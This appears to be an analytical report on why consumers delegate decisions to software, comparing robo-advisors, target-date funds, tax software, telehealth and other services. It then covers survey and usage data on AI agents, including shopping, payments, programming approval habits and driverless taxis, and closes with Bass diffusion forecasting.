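| Who chooses | Client | Employer | Filer | Borrower | Patient, if the clinician offers it |
| Payment and licensing rules | No barrier | Legal shield for employers | No barrier | Tighter rules for rival banks | Little Medicare payment before 2020 |
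| Effort left to the customer | A questionnaire | None | Most of the work | Some paperwork | The visit, without the trip |
| Offered by firms people already use | Mostly brokers | Yes, through the employer | Mostly separate brands | Mostly separate lenders | Often the patient's own clinic |
| Access to a human | Usually | Not part of the fund | Optional extra | Telephone or email | Always |
| Complexity | Higher for the wealthy | Low | Very low to very high | High | Depends on the need for an examination |
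| Frequency | One decision, then continuous | No decision, then continuous | Yearly | Every few years | A few times a year, more in therapy |
| Price against the alternative | About a quarter of an adviser's fee | Low | Lower, sometimes free | Slightly higher on most loans | Similar, minus travel |
| Stakes | High | High | Moderate | High | Low to high |

### Choice by an employer or professional

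When an employer or lender adopts a service, it decides for many people at once, and anyone who does nothing becomes a user. These services should spread faster than ones people must seek out, and automated underwriting did spread much faster than online mortgage lending.

This factor also has the best evidence, which comes from the randomly timed start of automatic enrolment in Britain and from the American company that changed its default savings rate. Both studies measured saving, though, not whether people let software invest for them. The evidence on investing is only a correlation. Vanguard's savers are somewhat more likely to hold a single target-date fund where employers enrol them, but that difference is small compared with the gap in uptake between target-date funds and robo-advisors.

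The low uptake of managed accounts in the same plans is more informative, because the employers and the type of savings are the same. One obvious difference is that savers have to ask for a managed account, but these accounts also usually cost more.

### Payment and licensing rules

If rules hold a service back, its uptake should jump when they are loosened. Telehealth use jumped when Medicare's payment rules were loosened in March 2020, but the pandemic began at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the jump came from payment. The lapse in Medicare telehealth payment in autumn 2025 is better evidence, because doctors' offices stayed open and remote visits fell more in traditional Medicare than in private Medicare plans, which could keep paying for them.

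Legal permission doesn't guarantee growth. No American law blocked robo-advisors or tax software, and telehealth's share of visits fell by more than a third between 2021 and 2024 even though Medicare's rules hardly changed. Rules can also affect uptake through people or firms other than the user. The 2006 pension law made employers less afraid of lawsuits, and tighter bank regulation led borrowers to use other lenders.

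### Effort left to the customer

Tax software has higher uptake than robo-advisors, even though it leaves people more to do. Filers still do most of the work with tax software, yet it has 40 percent of its market, compared with 2 percent for robo-advisors, which leave their clients almost nothing to do.

The effort of starting seems to matter more than the effort of continuing. A robo-advisor's client has to find the service, fill in a questionnaire and move her money. Someone who switches tax programs has to enter last year's details again, while a worker in a default fund doesn't have to do anything.

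Two experiments fit this explanation. The IRS's letters about free filing left people to do the work themselves and had little effect. In Lambrecht and colleagues' investment exercise, far fewer people ended up with all their money in cash when the algorithm placed the trades than when it only gave advice. That exercise changed the default as well as the effort required, so we can't separate their effects.

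### Offers from firms people already use

Employers and clinics already deal with the people they offer a service to, which is the same advantage Vanguard, Schwab and Fidelity had over the robo-advisor start-ups. The big banks' robo-advisors failed despite their millions of customers, which suggests that the existing relationship has to serve the same purpose as the new service. The IRS hears from nearly every household each year, but few of them used its free filing program. Online lenders grew without an existing customer base, mostly in refinancing. These are all correlations, since no study randomly varied which firm made the offer.

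### Access to a human

Access to a human did not predict uptake across the five cases. Telehealth always includes a clinician but accounts for 6 percent of visits, while target-date funds hold trillions of dollars without including an adviser.

Within robo-advice, access to a human looks more important than price. The newsletter post *Robo-advisors will grow* contrasts Schwab's service, the cheapest on the market, with Vanguard's far larger hybrid, which had about $115 billion at the time. It attributes the difference to the human adviser Vanguard placed between the client and the algorithm. But Vanguard had also moved many customers over from an older advised service, so the comparison can't show how many people joined for the adviser.

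A field experiment is more convincing. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering a product that would let customers invest in personal loans. They built a model to advise on these investments and showed its advice to bankers, who had the final say. The bankers changed some recommendations without lowering the average quality of the advice.

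The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first set of decisions and then received advice, at random, from one of three sources:

- the AI alone
- a banker working with the AI
- a banker working with the AI, with the advice labelled as human

Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, especially on the riskier loans, and they ended up better off. Knowing that the banker had used an AI made no significant difference. Customers therefore probably did not think that a banker and an AI together gave better advice than either alone, or they would have followed the openly joint advice more than the advice presented as human. An online follow-up experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable, and found no sign that they expected better advice.

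The people in the main experiment were visiting a bank branch, so they may like dealing with bankers more than most people do. The experiment also measured whether they followed advice they had already received, and someone who would follow a banker's advice might still never sign up for a service that offers it.

The near-random assignment of advisers at Vanguard has a similar limit, because it covers only people who had joined. Greig and colleagues estimate that a client would need a lump sum worth 9.6 percent of her initial wealth to accept a low-retention adviser in place of a high-retention one. That is $48,000 for someone with $500,000, which is surprising because high-retention advisers raised three-year retention by only about 4 percentage points. The estimate comes from a model of clients' beliefs and feelings rather than from actual payments.

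### Complexity and frequency

As expected, professionals mostly keep the complicated work within each market. Nearly all of the highest earners hire a tax preparer, first-time buyers often want to meet a loan officer, and surgeons rarely see patients by video. But many people with simple tax returns also hire preparers, so complexity doesn't explain the size of the paid market. The evidence is correlational, though it points the same way in four of the five cases.

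Uptake should also come sooner for frequent tasks, because people make up for the set-up effort faster and get used to the service. Patients in regular therapy and homeowners who refinance fit this prediction. Target-date funds don't, because one decision by the employer covers decades of trading and the saver needs no practice. Frequency probably matters more when a customer has to do something each time. Again, no experiment has isolated the effect of frequency.

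### Price and stakes

Low prices alone did not ensure high uptake. Free File and Direct File were free, yet very few eligible households used them. Online lenders gained customers even though they charged slightly more than banks on most loans. The best evidence that money matters comes from Wealthfront's cut to its account minimum, but the cut raised its total number of clients only modestly, and a minimum is a different obstacle from a fee.

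High stakes did not prevent uptake either. Retirement savings and mortgages are among a household's most important decisions, and automation spread quickly in both once employers and lenders had chosen it. Remote mental health care also became common, but it is weaker evidence because a human still gives the treatment. Stakes may affect how much people want a human involved alongside the software. In the German experiment, the banker's involvement mattered most when the investment was risky.

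### How academic reviews rank the factors

*Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, by Blut, Chong and colleagues, combined 1,935 samples totaling 737,112 users of many technologies. It measured how closely each factor was related to actual use, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). *From Tools to Agents*, by Li, Lai and Wang (2025), combined 136 experimental studies in which 119,358 people responded to an AI or to a human doing the same job. It measured how much a feature raised or lowered acceptance of the AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

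| Factor | Correlation with use, Blut and colleagues | Effect on acceptance of AI, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.56 | Not included |
| Performance | 0.46 | +0.48 |
| Fit with the user's life | 0.44 | Not included |
| Ease of use | 0.36 | Not included |
| Cost to the user | −0.26 | +0.37, but unstable |
| Software acts instead of advising | Not included | −0.34 |
| Sensitive personal data | Not included | −0.23 |
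| Choice by someone else | Not included | Not included |

Performance ranks near the top of both columns but is not among the nine factors, because all five services did their basic job. It hardly varied between the cases, so it can't explain why their uptake differed, but it might still matter a great deal for AI agents.

Habit comes first in the left-hand column partly because people who already use something frequently tend to call it a habit. Habit can also keep people from leaving an older method, as it seems to have done when Free File was the alternative.

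Cost weakly predicts use, as it did in the five cases. The odd result that people accept an AI more readily when they have to pay for it comes from only 8 of the 287 measurements Li and colleagues collected, and it depends on a few of those 8.

The factor with the best evidence in the five cases is whether someone other than the user chose the technology. Neither review covers it, because they mostly combine studies in which individuals answered questions about technology they would use themselves. An early version of the theory that Blut and colleagues tested, based on studies of employees, included whether use was voluntary, but the later version for consumers left this out.

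Research on self-service has the same gap. Blut, Wang and Schoefer reviewed 96 articles and found that most influences on customers work by making a service seem useful or easy to use. Baer and Leyer (2018), in *Identifying the Factors influencing Self-Service Technology Usage Intention*, stress familiarity and the demands on customers, and warn companies against forcing people to use self-service. This warning is compatible with the success of target-date funds, because people can leave a default.

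The reviews also cast doubt on algorithm aversion as the main cause of slow uptake. Li and colleagues found that people rated an AI 0.15 standard deviations below a human on average. If ratings follow a bell curve, the AI's average rating would be higher than about 44 percent of the human's ratings, compared with 50 percent if people had no preference. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a review with 76,142 participants, found a similar gap of 0.21, which had shrunk to almost nothing in recent studies and was smaller in more realistic ones. Such mild reluctance is unlikely to explain why robo-advisors manage only 2 percent of retail assets.

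A review of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer an AI when they think it more capable than a human and the task doesn't need personal treatment. A target-date fund, which treats everyone who retires in the same year alike, meets those conditions better than a tax return with many doubtful deductions.

Li and colleagues found that people are warier of software that acts than of software that advises, which is directly relevant to AI agents. But 280 of their 287 measurements come from hypothetical scenarios. Lambrecht and colleagues put real money at stake and found that people were about as willing to join when the algorithm would trade for them as when it would only advise.

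### What five cases cannot settle

Target-date funds differ from the other four cases in three ways: someone other than the customer made the choice, a law shielded the person choosing, and the customer had nothing to do. All three explanations of uptake fit the table equally well.

With nine factors and five cases, some explanations can fit by luck. If we mark each factor as present or absent in each case, there are 32 possible patterns. Two of them separate target-date funds from the other four cases, because the factor is either present only there or absent only there. A factor marked at random therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of separating them, and the chance that at least one of nine such factors does so is 44 percent. The ranking has to rest mainly on experiments and rule changes within each case, which vary fewer things at once.

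Selection is a further problem. People who expect slow uptake of AI agents cite robo-advisors and tax preparers because automation was slow there. Suppose 50 services handle frequent tasks and 50 handle rare ones, and 40 of the frequent ones and 10 of the rare ones spread quickly. Frequency clearly matters, but someone who studies only the services that spread slowly will find 10 frequent ones and 40 rare ones, and may conclude that frequency makes no difference.

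### Two successes: bill payment and navigation

Online bill payment and satellite navigation are useful checks because most Americans who could use them eventually did. Wells Fargo introduced online bill payment in 1995, according to Consumer Decoded. In 2000, households paid 81 percent of their bills by mail, according to Brookings' *Beyond the balance sheet*, which uses the US Postal Service's annual survey. Lexington Institute's *Postal Trendwatch* (2016) reports 47 percent for 2010 and 30 percent for 2015. The table compares 2005 figures from a presentation of the Postal Service's *Household Diary Study* with 2024 figures from Brookings.

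| Share of household bills | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | 67% | 13% |
| Online, by computer or mobile device | 12% | about 48% |
| Automatic deduction from a bank account | 11% | about 20% |

Bill payment succeeded on a larger scale than any service in the first table except target-date funds, but its uptake was not especially fast. Payment by computer overtook mail only around 2014, almost two decades after Wells Fargo began offering it. Falling fees had stopped helping well before then. Digital Transactions' *Electronic Bill Pay Gains At Paper's Expense, But Growth Is Slowing* reported that most banks had made the service free by the time of the 2007 survey, and that the rapid growth that accompanied the fee cuts might be ending.

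Most online bill payment is also self-service, since the customer still decides what to pay and when. Automatic deduction comes closest to delegation, and its share of bills rose only about 9 percentage points in 19 years.

Customers moved some parts of the billing process online and kept others on paper. The USPS Office of Inspector General studied one large American utility and found that 91 percent of its customers chose to get their bills by mail, even though they clearly preferred to pay online. In 2024, 43 percent of households still paid at least one bill by mail. Of those households, 42 percent said they did so to keep records, which was the most common reason.

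Navigation spread much faster. Pew Research Center's *Three-quarters of smartphone owners use location-based services* reports that the share of American adults who used their phones for directions or recommendations based on their location rose from 23 percent in May 2011 to 41 percent in 2012, though many of them may only have looked up a nearby restaurant. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 67 percent of smartphone owners used driving directions at least occasionally and 31 percent frequently. It also found that nearly two thirds of Americans owned a smartphone, so roughly 43 percent of Americans used driving directions at least occasionally and 20 percent frequently.

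A navigation app chooses the route, but the driver can ignore it at any turn. A wrong turn usually becomes obvious within minutes and does little harm. None of the five main cases has this advantage to the same degree. A saver may not learn for decades that her portfolio was poor, and a taxpayer may hear about a mistake only if the IRS writes to her. The fact that mistakes are minor and easy to spot could therefore be an important cause of fast uptake that we can't detect from the five cases.

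### Two published lists of conditions

Consumer Decoded draws on bill payment and navigation to predict that people will delegate decisions that are frequent, low-stakes, stable, easy to reverse and consistent in their results. It predicts that delegation will stall when the decision involves a person's identity, trust is fragile or people still want to choose for themselves.

Navigation and bill payment both fit the list of conditions well, although people were not quick to adopt bill payment. It is harder to explain why far more Americans use target-date funds than robo-advisors, because both invest long-term savings by rule and so score almost the same on every condition.

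Consumer Decoded's other example of failure also counts against its list of conditions. Amazon's Dash buttons let people reorder a household product with one press, but Amazon discontinued them. Reordering the same detergent is frequent, cheap and predictable, so the list implies that the buttons should have spread. Customers may still have wanted to choose, but that explanation could be offered for any product that fails. The conditions may help to predict what people will delegate when they make that choice themselves, but they don't cover cases where someone else makes it for them.

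MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Forces That Shape AI's Uneven Progress* gives a different list of factors that slow automation at work, including the need for judgement, low tolerance for errors, the wish for human reassurance, regulation and inertia. Regulation and the wish for reassurance fit telehealth and hybrid robo-advisors. The need for judgement fits poorly, because software took over much of mortgage underwriting within a decade.

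Inertia slowed uptake in some cases and sped it up in others. It kept taxpayers with their preparers and bill payers mailing their payments, but it also kept workers in target-date funds they had never chosen. The article's main example, the airline cockpit, is similar. Autopilots have been standard since the 1980s, and passengers accepted them without having to choose them. Airlines made that decision, and regulators help decide how many pilots stay in the cockpit.

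## How people use AI agents so far

Most people who use an AI agent at home chose it themselves, and they differ in how much they let it do. Someone who needs a flight can ask an AI which airline is cheapest and book the ticket herself. She can also have an agent fill in the booking and wait for her approval before it pays, or tell it to buy the ticket without checking with her once the fare drops below $300.

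Many Americans now ask AI for advice, but far fewer let it act with their approval, and very few let it spend money unsupervised. A traveller, for example, has fully delegated a purchase only if the agent buys without asking first. Programmers have delegated the most to agents, and their records are the best evidence of how habits change with experience.

### From asking to acting

A Pew survey of 5,119 people found that 49 percent of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The most common use was searching for information, which 42 percent of adults did, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Nearly half of online shoppers use AI before buying, according to PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026).

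People also use chatbots more for advice than for getting tasks done. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues, in which "asking" made up nearly half of all prompts, a larger share than "doing". Even the "doing" prompts often produced a draft that the user still had to send.

Blackbox's *Are AI Agents Rewriting The Consumer Adoption Curve?* compares the levels within one sample, 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Respondents could pick more than one answer to describe how they typically used AI:

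| Typical use of AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Answering questions or helping them think | 72% |
| Planning or researching decisions | 47% |
| Taking actions with their approval | 29% |
| Automating tasks in the background | 26% |

Many more people use AI to plan than let it act. Almost as many let it run in the background as let it act with approval, though the background tasks may be harmless ones such as sorting email. The true shares are probably lower, because 76 percent of the respondents described themselves as early or fairly early adopters of technology. Sumsub, an identity-verification company with an interest in the subject, paid for the survey.

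### Counting the people who use agents

Estimates of how many Americans use AI agents range from 8 to 68 percent. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reports the lower figure, from a June 2026 survey of 7,675 US adults by the public relations firm Channel V Media. Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, reported the higher figure in November, from a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON. In that survey, 68 percent said they used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task.

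Since only about half of adults used chatbots in February, many of SEON's respondents probably counted chatbots or voice assistants as agents. Channel V Media's 8 percent is more believable, but the firm has not published the definition of an agent it gave respondents.

Company records avoid this problem. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, studied its agent Codex. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 for programming, and people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. The table covers people who used ChatGPT or Codex in the four weeks to 11 June 2026. Output means the amount of text and code the two products generated.

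| Type of user | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Accounts through an organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

Codex has a small share of users and a large share of volume, the reverse of telehealth. If 1 percent of personal users account for 16.5 percent of output, each of them gets about 20 times as much output from Codex as the average user gets from ChatGPT. Output exaggerates the difference, because an agent that works through many steps generates far more text than its user reads.

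Agent use may be higher than the 1 percent figure, since ChatGPT can also browse the web and run code. Even so, the gap between personal and organisational accounts is wide. Organisations have more programming to hand over, and some encourage staff to use agents.

Use of AI agents can spread quickly within a company. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026, but by early April it produced about 20 percent of their AI output, and a month later about 75 percent. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time and did not limit use. Uptake will probably be slower at other employers, because few have staff who know the product as well. Growth outside OpenAI has still been fast. The number of people using Codex each week rose more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

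### What people ask a consumer agent to do

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) provides the best records of agent use outside the workplace. The researchers, five of the six of whom worked for the AI search company Perplexity, studied its web browser, Comet, which has a built-in agent that can click, type and send messages on the user's behalf. They classified the requests that a random sample of 100,000 agent users made between July and October 2025, counting only those in which the agent took control of the browser or acted in another program, such as email.

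Personal tasks made up 55 percent of requests, work 30 percent and education 16 percent. Productivity, such as editing documents and managing accounts, was the largest category at 36 percent. Learning and research made up 21 percent, shopping 10 percent and travel 7 percent. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9 percent.

These were early users. About 28 percent worked in digital technology, and people in richer countries were much more likely to use the agent. The people who got Comet first, in July, made less than twice as many agent requests per day of access as those who got it when Perplexity opened it to everyone in October. Their total per person was nine times as high, but they had 105 days of access and the October group had at most 20.

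The most useful figures for judging delegation are how often people asked the agent to search and how often they asked it to act. A single request can include both.

| Goal of the request | Included searching | Included acting |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | 93% | 9.5% booked |
| Lodging | 93% | 5.5% booked |
| Goods | 72% | 20% added to the cart, at most 5% bought |
| Restaurants | 74% | 25% booked |
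| Services | 55% | 20% bought |
| Investments and banking | 29% searched for stocks | 8% bought or sold stocks |
| Jobs | 57% | 66% completed applications |

The low figures for flights and hotels are weak evidence that people are reluctant to let an agent book for them, because travellers who book for themselves also search many times for each ticket they buy. The differences between the rows are more informative. People asked the agent to book restaurants more often than flights, perhaps because a restaurant table usually costs nothing to reserve and is easy to cancel.

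Job applications fit that explanation poorly, since a bad application is hard to take back. But they involve filling in the same details repeatedly, so the agent saves a lot of time. Applicants also pay nothing, but payment can't fully explain people's choices, because they asked the agent to buy services about four times as often as goods.

These figures count what users asked for, not what the agent finished. They also combine purchases the user confirmed at the last step with those the agent made alone, so the share of purchases by agents acting alone is lower still. The automatic classification matched a checked set of 1,000 requests 81 percent of the time at this level of detail, so the smallest percentages are rough.

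### How approval habits change with experience

Programmers have used agents longer than most shoppers, and programming work is easier to check and undo. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users have to approve each action unless they change the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users on two measures.

| | New users | Experienced users |
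|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer steps in advance, but they interrupt almost twice as often per turn (one stretch of the agent's work before it stops). Anthropic's explanation is that someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent work on its own interrupts when she sees a problem. She therefore spends fewer checking hours (S in the inequality for when delegation is worthwhile) on steps that would have been fine anyway.

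Experience may not fully explain the rise from 20 to 40 percent. On the first measure, Anthropic counted users as experienced at around 750 sessions and included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the study's publication in February 2026, someone had to average about five a day. People who were always inclined to trust the agent are more likely to use it that much, so part of the rise may come from cautious users dropping out.

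Even experienced users still approved some actions manually in more than half of their sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's releases of better models, so growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

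Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73 percent of them and that only 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions. These agents have mostly worked where mistakes do little harm, so their record is a poor guide to how people will supervise agents that spend money.

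The design of the product also affects how much people delegate. In its June report on the economic use of its models, Anthropic (2026) rated conversations from 1 to 5 by how many decisions they left to the AI. Claude Code conversations scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in its chat and office products, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but a single instruction in Claude Code. The gap in scores persisted when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model.

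The two products attract different people, and a programmer may prefer to give one instruction and leave. But the same person may also delegate more in a product that continues by itself than in one that waits for a reply. Similarly, employers put workers' savings in a default fund unless the workers choose another.

Laboratory research also favours a middle course between approving everything and approving nothing. *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn't Technology*, a webinar summary from Wharton Human-AI Research, reports that people feel more comfortable with agents that check in at important decisions. This fits the finding that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its answers. One drawback, according to the same summary, is that people have less reason to check agents carefully as they become more accurate, so the remaining mistakes are harder to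 catch.

### What people say about letting agents pay

A programmer can usually reverse an agent's bad edit, but a payment to the wrong seller is harder to undo. Most people say they don't want an agent to make payments on its own.

Forrester, a research firm, surveyed online adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada in April 2026. Three quarters were uncomfortable letting an agent buy and pay for something by itself, even within spending limits and rules they had set, according to Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*. Many were happy for an agent to recommend products, and some would let it fill a shopping cart. They expected the AI company to take responsibility for a mistaken purchase, but they doubted that anyone would protect them, so they thought they would bear pL, the expected cost of an error.

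Other surveys give very different results. MediaPost (2026) reports one by the marketing agency Croud, and YouGov ran another with 1,000 Americans. Chain Store Age and Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, describe a third by the consultancy Accenture. The table also includes surveys by SEON and Forrester, and lists the surveys with the vaguest questions first.

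| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Croud, August 2026, Americans | Open to AI buying on their behalf? | 69% yes |
| YouGov, Americans | Likely to let AI make purchases? | 42% very or somewhat likely |
| SEON, November 2026, US adults | Comfortable with an agent using their card for a purchase they requested? | 50% uncomfortable |
| Accenture, June 2026, consumers | Willing to let an agent make the final choice, within limits, before they pay? | 32% yes |
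| Forrester, April 2026, online adults in three countries | Comfortable with an agent that buys and pays alone, within limits? | about 75% uncomfortable |
| Accenture, June 2026, consumers | Willing to let an agent shop and pay alone? | 9% yes |

Support falls as survey questions get closer to describing an unsupervised payment, much as interest in Direct File fell when surveys described a real choice. The surveys sampled different people, so wording can't explain the whole range of results. But Accenture asked the same people both of its questions, and willingness fell from 32 to 9 percent when the agent would also pay.

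General questions about trust are even less useful. Accenture also reported that 74 percent of respondents trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend. Few respondents would let an agent buy something on its own, so hardly any of the 74 percent can have meant that they would give it their credit card.

Surveys can also produce a high figure by counting everyone who would delegate at least one task. Channel V Media found that 40 percent of Americans would hand at least one everyday task to an agent, but the most popular task, booking a restaurant, attracted only 12 percent. Buying groceries attracted 11 percent and managing a smart home 10 percent. Only 6 percent would let an agent teach their children, and 5 percent would let it buy a car. If a survey listed five tasks and each appealed to a random 10 percent of people, 41 percent would pick at least one (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41).

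PYMNTS's *Power Users Show Businesses How Agentic AI Goes Mainstream* reports the same preference for small stakes. People were most tolerant of AI agents doing tasks that are repetitive, cheap and easy to reverse, and least tolerant when tasks had long-term consequences or put a lot of money at risk. One person may let an AI reorder household supplies but not touch her investments or insurance. The underlying survey asked 2,299 US adults about 54 possible uses, according to PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*.

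In SEON's survey, 34 percent of Millennials were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, compared with 47 percent of Gen Z, 52 percent of Gen X and 65 percent of Boomers. Millennials may be less reluctant than Gen Z because they have more purchases to manage or more experience of paying online.

Some of the reluctance could fade with practice. In Accenture's survey, 31 percent said they would be more comfortable with autonomous agents after one had handled a small, routine order well, provided they could override it and have mistakes corrected. This matches how Claude Code's users behave, but the survey respondents were only predicting their own reactions.

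Forrester expects the change to be slow and points to Apple Pay, which lets people pay with a phone instead of a card. More than a decade after Apple Pay's launch, only one in four US online adults in Forrester's survey had used it to buy something in the past three months. The comparison is better evidence about payment habits than about delegation, since Apple Pay customers still decide what to buy.

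### Checkout inside ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI tested whether people would change where they pay by launching Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy products without leaving ChatGPT (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out 'instant' purchases directly from ChatGPT*). Two weeks later, Walmart (2025) announced that its customers would soon be able to "simply chat and buy". From November, Walmart offered about 200,000 products this way, according to The Paypers.

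Shoppers who could buy Walmart products inside ChatGPT did so about a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's website, according to figures from a Walmart executive in Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The shoppers weren't randomly assigned to the two routes, and those who clicked through may have been closer to buying. The gap was still enough for Walmart to drop the arrangement.

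OpenAI shut down Instant Checkout within six months, and only about 12 merchants went live, according to The Keyword. OpenAI said the first version was not flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products, according to Grocery Dive. Walmart now runs its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, where customers link their Walmart accounts and pay Walmart.

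Instant Checkout is weak evidence about delegation, because shoppers still decided on each purchase themselves. It is better evidence about habit, since The Keyword reports that people preferred to pay on familiar retail sites where they had saved their accounts and payment methods. Saved details also keep people with their tax software.

Retailers can also limit what an agent may do. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers are divided over how much access to give shopping agents to their websites, and that Amazon blocks other companies' agents. This is a serious restriction because Amazon received 3.5 percent of all agent requests in the 2025 Comet records, more than any other retailer. A shopper who wants an agent to compare prices across every shop may not be able to use one, so low uptake partly reflects what sellers permit,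 as it does with telehealth when clinics offer few video appointments.

### Asking AI about money and letting it trade

Many Americans already ask AI for financial advice. Gallup and the brokerage Edward Jones surveyed 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over between 20 March and 6 April 2026. About 20 percent had recently asked AI for financial advice, including a quarter of those under 46 (Semafor, *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows*, 2026). News reports differ on whether the 20 percent refers to all adults or only to those who had looked for advice.

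Somewhere between 5 and 15 percent of investors use a robo-advisor. At least as many Americans ask AI about money, if the figure for AI use covers all adults. The two uses differ, because someone who asks a chatbot about index funds still has to decide whether to buy one and then place the order.

People don't need much confidence in AI to ask it for advice. Only about 3 in 10 adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise in managing money, and just 3 percent had a great deal, according to The Commercial Record (2026). For financial advisers, 79 percent had at least some confidence. Yet among people who had looked for financial advice, only about a third had gone to a professional adviser, while 73 percent had relied on their own internet research. Asking a chatbot or searching the web costs little, and the person can ignore a bad answer.

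Letting AI trade would require much more confidence, and few of Comet's early users tried it. Investment and banking made up 2.25 percent of their agent requests. Three quarters of those were for a summary or analysis of investment information, and only 7.8 percent were to buy or sell stocks. Requests to trade were about 1 in 570 of all agent requests.

Some developers build agents that trade. In Anthropic's study of agent actions, placing cryptocurrency trades for profit was among the groups of actions with the most autonomy, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10. Anthropic could not tell whether these trades were real or simulated. Professional traders have also used software to place orders for decades, so developers' interest in trading agents is weak evidence of what a saver with a retirement account would do.

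Most people seem to consult AI about their finances only occasionally. Anthropic found that investment questions were more common at weekends, when people had time for personal matters. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are an unusual case, because passengers let software act alone with their lives at stake. In a YouGov poll, 57 percent of Americans said they definitely would not let AI drive them and their family on the highway without human oversight. Only 28 percent would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase, the most popular task in the poll. Yet Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

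The poll and the ride count are compatible because a service can grow quickly while most people avoid it. If each passenger took one ride a week, half a million weekly rides would need only 500,000 passengers, about 0.2 percent of American adults. The share who did not rule out a highway ride, 43 percent, is more than 200 times as large.

The poll also asked about highways, but in late November 2026 Waymo's half a million weekly rides were on city streets, where speeds are lower. California had barred its cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country.

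A passenger in a driverless taxi also gives up less control than the name suggests, because she would otherwise have trusted a driver she had never met. She needs no lengthy set-up and quickly notices if the car goes the wrong way. A car owner who enjoys driving, or who trusts her own skill more than a stranger's, would give up much more control.

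## How reliable forecasts from past technologies are

Few consumers use an agent such as Codex so far. Agents could stay rare or become as common as online banking, and the early figures are consistent with either outcome. In such cases, forecasters often use the growth curve of an older product. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known curve in 1969 to describe how households adopt durable goods.

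### The Bass model

The model starts from a ceiling, m, which is the share of the population that will ever adopt the product. F(t) is the fraction of those eventual adopters who have done so by year t. Among the ones who have not, the yearly rate of adoption is

p + qF(t)

The coefficient p stands for adoption that doesn't depend on other people, such as buying a product after seeing an advertisement, and q stands for imitation, which strengthens as more people have the product. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, add that more owners also attract more apps and support services, which makes the product more useful to the next buyer.

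If nobody has the product at the start, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) · e^(−(p+q)t))

and the share of the whole population that has adopted by year t is m × F(t).

Marketing researchers commonly quote average values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, eventual adopters initially join at a rate of 3 percent a year. Once half have joined, the rest join at a rate of 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.22, or 22 percent a year.

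The table shows the share of the population that would have adopted by each year under three sets of assumptions.

| Year | Ceiling 10%, average p and q | Ceiling 60%, average p and q | Ceiling 60%, p = 0.005, q = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 8.1% | 48.8% | 14.9% |
| 15 | 9.7% | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 59.8% | 52.8% |

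Nobody knows p and q for a new product. A forecaster who did could tell the two ceilings apart within a year, because one curve would always be six times as high as the other. The right-hand column combines the high ceiling with a slower start, and for five years it stays within 0.1 percentage points of the low-ceiling column. A survey of 5,000 people couldn't distinguish them, since its margin of error in year 5 would be about half a percentage point. By year 20, the high-ceiling product has five times as many users as the other.

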